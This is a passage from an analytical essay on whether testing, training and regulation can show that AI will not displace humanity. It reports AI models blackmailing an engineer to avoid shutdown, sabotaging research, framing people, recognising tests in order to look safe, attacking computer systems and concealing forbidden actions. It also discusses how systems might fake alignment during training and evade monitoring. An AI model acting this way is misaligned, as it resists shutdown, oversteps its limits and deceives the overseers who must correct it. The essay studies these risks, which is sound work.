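A single counterexample is enough to prove that aligned systems *need not* make a safe society, so the claim doesn't depend on those studies. Suppose a lake can replace 1,000 fish a year, and twenty boats each have a legal quota of 60. The AI system on each boat could obey the law and its owner, and together the boats could still take 1,200 fish a year until the lake is empty. Großmann points out that if we call the systems misaligned because the result was bad, alignment becomes impossible to test in advance.

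Showing that such failures would lead to displacement is much harder. People can notice that the fish are disappearing and lower the quota. Großmann recommends this kind of continuous monitoring and adjustment, and still regards alignment as an important way to control risk. It has not been proved that the harm would outpace these adjustments, or that people would lose the ability to make them.

### What machine parts need

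The most sweeping of these arguments concerns the machines' physical needs. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, the writer Remmelt presents an argument by the systems theorist Forrest Landry, which they call substrate-needs convergence. It applies to AI that can maintain itself without people, and it concludes that such AI would necessarily cause human extinction, whatever its goals. The argument has five steps:

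1. Machine parts wear out, so a self-sufficient AI has to make replacements, which requires mines, chemical plants and factories.
2. The parts and their software vary, and each variant affects its surroundings in slightly different ways.
3. Some of these effects help more parts of the same kind to exist. The variants that cause them become more common, even if nobody planned it.
4. Machines and people need different conditions. Making chips involves melting silicon at more than 1,400°C, while people need to stay near room temperature.
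5. No control system can detect and correct every effect, so the environment gradually changes to suit machines until people can't survive in it.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Remmelt gives reasons why selection would be fast, including standardised parts and existing software that machines can reuse, but gives no calculation.

A critic replied in the comments that an aligned superintelligence could notice the problem and prevent it by keeping most of its machinery on uninhabited planets, or by running many copies of itself that constantly check one another and shut down any that have changed. For software, a standard 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from a file, would miss a random change only about once in 10⁷⁷ times. Remmelt answers that such methods work for altered data but not for something as complicated as the combined effects of thousands of factories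 on their surroundings.

Those effects are harder to check, but that doesn't show that checking them is impossible. A controller also doesn't have to predict every harmful effect. Anything that threatened to kill everyone would eventually show up in people's health, and a system that monitored it could respond even if nobody had listed the cause beforehand. It might respond too late, but that depends on how fast the harm spread, which the argument doesn't establish.

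The third step describes ordinary natural selection, so the Price equation applies to it. The unproved step is the fifth, which requires selection to outpace correction for centuries. In the example of the rule-benders, correction outpaced selection once developers caught more than one in six, even though they never caught them all. Remmelt makes the good point in reply that correction removes the variants it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to spread. But nobody has shown that those variants would be undetectable, harmful to people and better at spreading, all at once and for long enough to matter. A proof that no control method is perfect would, like the undecidability theorems, leave open how often a good one fails.

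People can also regulate selection before it starts. Hendrycks suggests limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition that drives selection. Landry's argument applies only once machines no longer need people to make their parts, so a ban on self-sufficient machine industry would keep it from applying for as long as the ban held.

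## Whether testing and experience can stand in for a proof

Competition among AI systems would displace people only if it did harm faster than people could correct it, and engineers are good at correction. They made most technologies safe without first proving them safe. When bridges collapsed in the 1870s, engineers worked out why and built better ones. On this view, AI will also become safe through trial, measurement and correction. If that is right, a long enough record of testing could give us a principled reason to expect that AI will not displace humanity, even without a proof.

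### Why AI might be easy to control

Belrose and Pope defended an optimistic version of this position in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply from a more pessimistic critic.

Belrose and Pope mainly argue that developers have far more access to an AI system than parents have to a child, because developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Training automatically adjusts these numbers in whatever direction improves the network's score. Belrose and Pope argue that secret plots would therefore not last. The parts of a network used for a plot would not improve its score, so training would repurpose them for something that did.

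They also argue that methods of control are easier to test on AI than on people. A developer can put copies of one model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time. They add that human values can't be very complicated, since children learn them in a few years, and that an AI that learned morality before it became powerful would want to stay moral. Each generation of controllable systems could then help people control the next.

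The argument about plots works only if plotting lowers the system's training score. Suppose a system with an unintended aim performs well in training because it expects developers to change it otherwise. The aim then helps its score, so training would not tend to remove it. Training can also leave a system with the wrong aim without any plotting, as it did with the coin-collecting agent. As for morality, a system may know what people value without being motivated by it.

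### Does good training carry over?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which kinds of training would prevent this and whether the improvement would extend to situations unlike those in training.

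Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so it could not have read about them. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
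|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last row is the best evidence for the engineers' position. The model was trained to advise people facing a dilemma, then tested on a dilemma it faced itself and could act on. The training still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and the model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

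Another experiment used documents about those principles and stories about AI systems behaving well, none of them aimed at the test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that such improvements lasted through later training with rewards.

But training on examples that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test and not on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

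AI can also speed up correction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These results support the hope that each generation of AI can help control the next, at least for faults that researchers can already measure. Researchers have no comparable test for whether thousands of AI systems together would leave people enough farmland.

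Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is less encouraging about alignment training as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for the team in December that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

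These findings are compatible because some alignment training carries over to new situations and some doesn't. Researchers mostly learn which by trying it, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their best methods work. Researchers can work without that understanding when a failed attempt does no harm, but the lack of it makes it hard to predict what will happen in a situation that nobody can try first.

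### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. For example, a drug trial with 3,000 volunteers and no bad reactions suggests a rate below one in a thousand.

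Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

A failure rate of one in a million may still be far too high for a system that many people use. If a system has a million opportunities a year to cause a catastrophe, and the probability is one in a million each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. Keeping the yearly chance below 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million, and supporting that rate would take 300 million trials without a failure.

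Developers can run that many tests by computer, but the rule also requires the trials to be independent and drawn from the conditions of real use. A million slightly different versions of one question may amount to little more than a single trial if the model treats them all alike. The coin-collecting agent could have succeeded a million times with the coin in its usual place. The rule would correctly put its failure rate in that situation below three in a million, but the agent would still have gone to the wrong place when the coin moved.

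For many ordinary faults, developers can meet both requirements. For example, they can test an AI medical assistant on a large random sample of real questions to estimate how often it recommends a dangerous dose, then correct the faults they find and test it again. A proof would add little here, even if somebody could define a dangerous dose precisely enough to prove anything about it.

### The situation nobody can try first

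In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if future systems will face choices that current ones don't.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes safe situations, in which an AI system could not escape human control even if it tried, from dangerous ones, in which it could. Developers can test only in safe situations, but they need to know how the system will behave in dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and regards it as the most fundamental problem in controlling AI systems' motivations.

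The 3/n rule can't solve this problem, because all the trials took place while the system was too weak to displace anyone. Even three million passed tests would include none in which it had the chance. The system might behave the same way once it had that chance, just as most honest cashiers remain honest when they become managers. But that is a claim about its motives, which the number of passed tests doesn't establish.

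A system may also notice that it is being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a perfect score on a test of misaligned behaviour but often recognised the test as artificial. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, it misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. If the perfect score had come from 1,000 trials, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 0.3%, a limit about 27 times lower than the 8% rate.

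This case fairly counts in the engineers' favour, since people found the fault in their test and corrected for it. It is less certain that they can keep doing so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence about what a system is thinking could therefore become poorer as systems become more dangerous. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that each of the company's measurement methods has some shortcoming.

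Engineers also rely on correcting failures, which requires people who are still able to correct them. Lindsey describes incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Researchers could investigate these incidents and improve the training because the damage was limited. After a permanent displacement, people would not be able to correct the training and try again.

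Carlsmith proposes four steps towards making a system's good behaviour extend to dangerous situations:

1. Make sure that the system follows instructions in safe situations, and measure this accurately.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour there to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another, until developers can justifiably predict what it will do in dangerous ones.
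4. Give it instructions that rule out taking power.

The third step is the closest to ordinary engineering. Developers can't test the change from safe to dangerous situations, but they can study similar changes that are harmless, such as giving a system new tools or training a more capable version. The number of changes they study matters more than the number of conversations within each. If the behaviour carries over in all 20 changes studied, the exact version of the formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on the chance of failure in the next one. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 changes. The same arithmetic applies to Belrose and Pope's argument about successive generations. Twenty well-behaved generations would be encouraging, but they would be far from a guarantee that the 21st would behave well.

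These figures assume that developers count successes without understanding why they happen. A fuse deserves more trust than its record justifies, because engineers know why it works. A comparable understanding of how training shapes an AI's motives could justify more confidence than counting can, and it would be a principled reason, in the full sense, to expect that AI will not displace humanity. Carlsmith says that the first three of the four steps need significant scientific progress, and hopes that AI will do much of the work. Carlsmith does not call the steps a solution and is not confident even in calling them a plan.

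They are also meant for only one kind of displacement. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith sets aside gradual disempowerment to focus on systems that deliberately seize power. Experience may be a better guide to the gradual kind, because people could watch wages, land ownership and political influence change. But they would have to watch the whole society, since a test of any single AI system could show no problem.

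### Between proof and trust

Safety cases, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use, are an attempt to combine incomplete kinds of evidence. A developer might claim, for example, that its staff can use a new model for six months without a catastrophe. It would then give reasons, perhaps that the model lacks a skill that every known route to catastrophe requires, and that safeguards would stop the model even if it had the skill. It would support each reason with evidence and explain why the test conditions resemble real use.

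A safety case can contain a proof where one is available, such as a guarantee that a piece of software meets its specification, and test results elsewhere. Unlike trust, it lets critics point to the step they reject. But people can make mistakes in the argument, so the chance that it is wrong must be added to the risk it estimates, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training with rewards on the most advanced models. Häggström applied the burden of proof to the release of a finished system. This proposal would apply it earlier, which makes sense if a model could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are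 harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or reactors, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. When staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company protects against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. A safety case would have to show that these protections are enough for the particular model.

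The strength of a safety case depends on the reasons it uses. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it lacks the skills to displace humanity, which tests can show fairly well. A safety case for a superintelligence couldn't use that argument. It would have to rely on the system's motives and on safeguards against something more capable than its overseers, where the evidence is weakest. So a safety case may give a principled basis for using today's systems and still leave a gap in the argument that a superintelligence would not displace humanity.

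A company also has a commercial reason to find its own safety case convincing, so it matters who else has to be convinced.

### Who would have to show what?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading developers to assess the risks of their systems and submit to outside testing. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

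A 90-day delay would allow three million automated trials, at about 33,000 a day. It would be most useful for finding faults that developers already know how to look for. Ninety days is too short to observe harm that takes years to develop, and testing a dangerous situation directly would be unsafe however long the delay.

Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their systems. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that careful work will be enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The outline can be good either way, since a law that makes developers look for problems is useful even if some of the problems have no known solution.

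On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for a different approach in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on these limits and raise them in steps, showing before each step that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

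The two proposals therefore have different defaults. A developer that had met its duties under Amodei's outline could apparently continue unless the government decided that its training was too risky, whereas Altman and Brockman's proposal would keep a developer below the limit unless it could show adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman's default is closer to the burden of proof that Häggström and Price defend. But an agreement among companies is easier to leave than a law, and each company would gain by leaving first. Amodei's outline is stronger on this point because it would give outsiders access and the government power to intervene.

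Altman and Brockman also need a measure of capability for their limits. They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A limit on perplexity would protect people only if perplexity tracked dangerous abilities. Two models might predict text equally well even though one was much better at long-term planning. Both could then stay within the limit when the safeguards were adequate only for the weaker planner.

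In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for supporting regulation. The term refers to companies influencing regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The accusation is a good reason to check whom each rule would benefit, but it isn't evidence that AI systems are safe, because a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary.

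Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei's role but worries that the industry would be left to regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Independent evaluators would partly answer both complaints if the companies did not choose them or write their tests. But the evaluators would still have no test results from the first situation in which a system could displace people.
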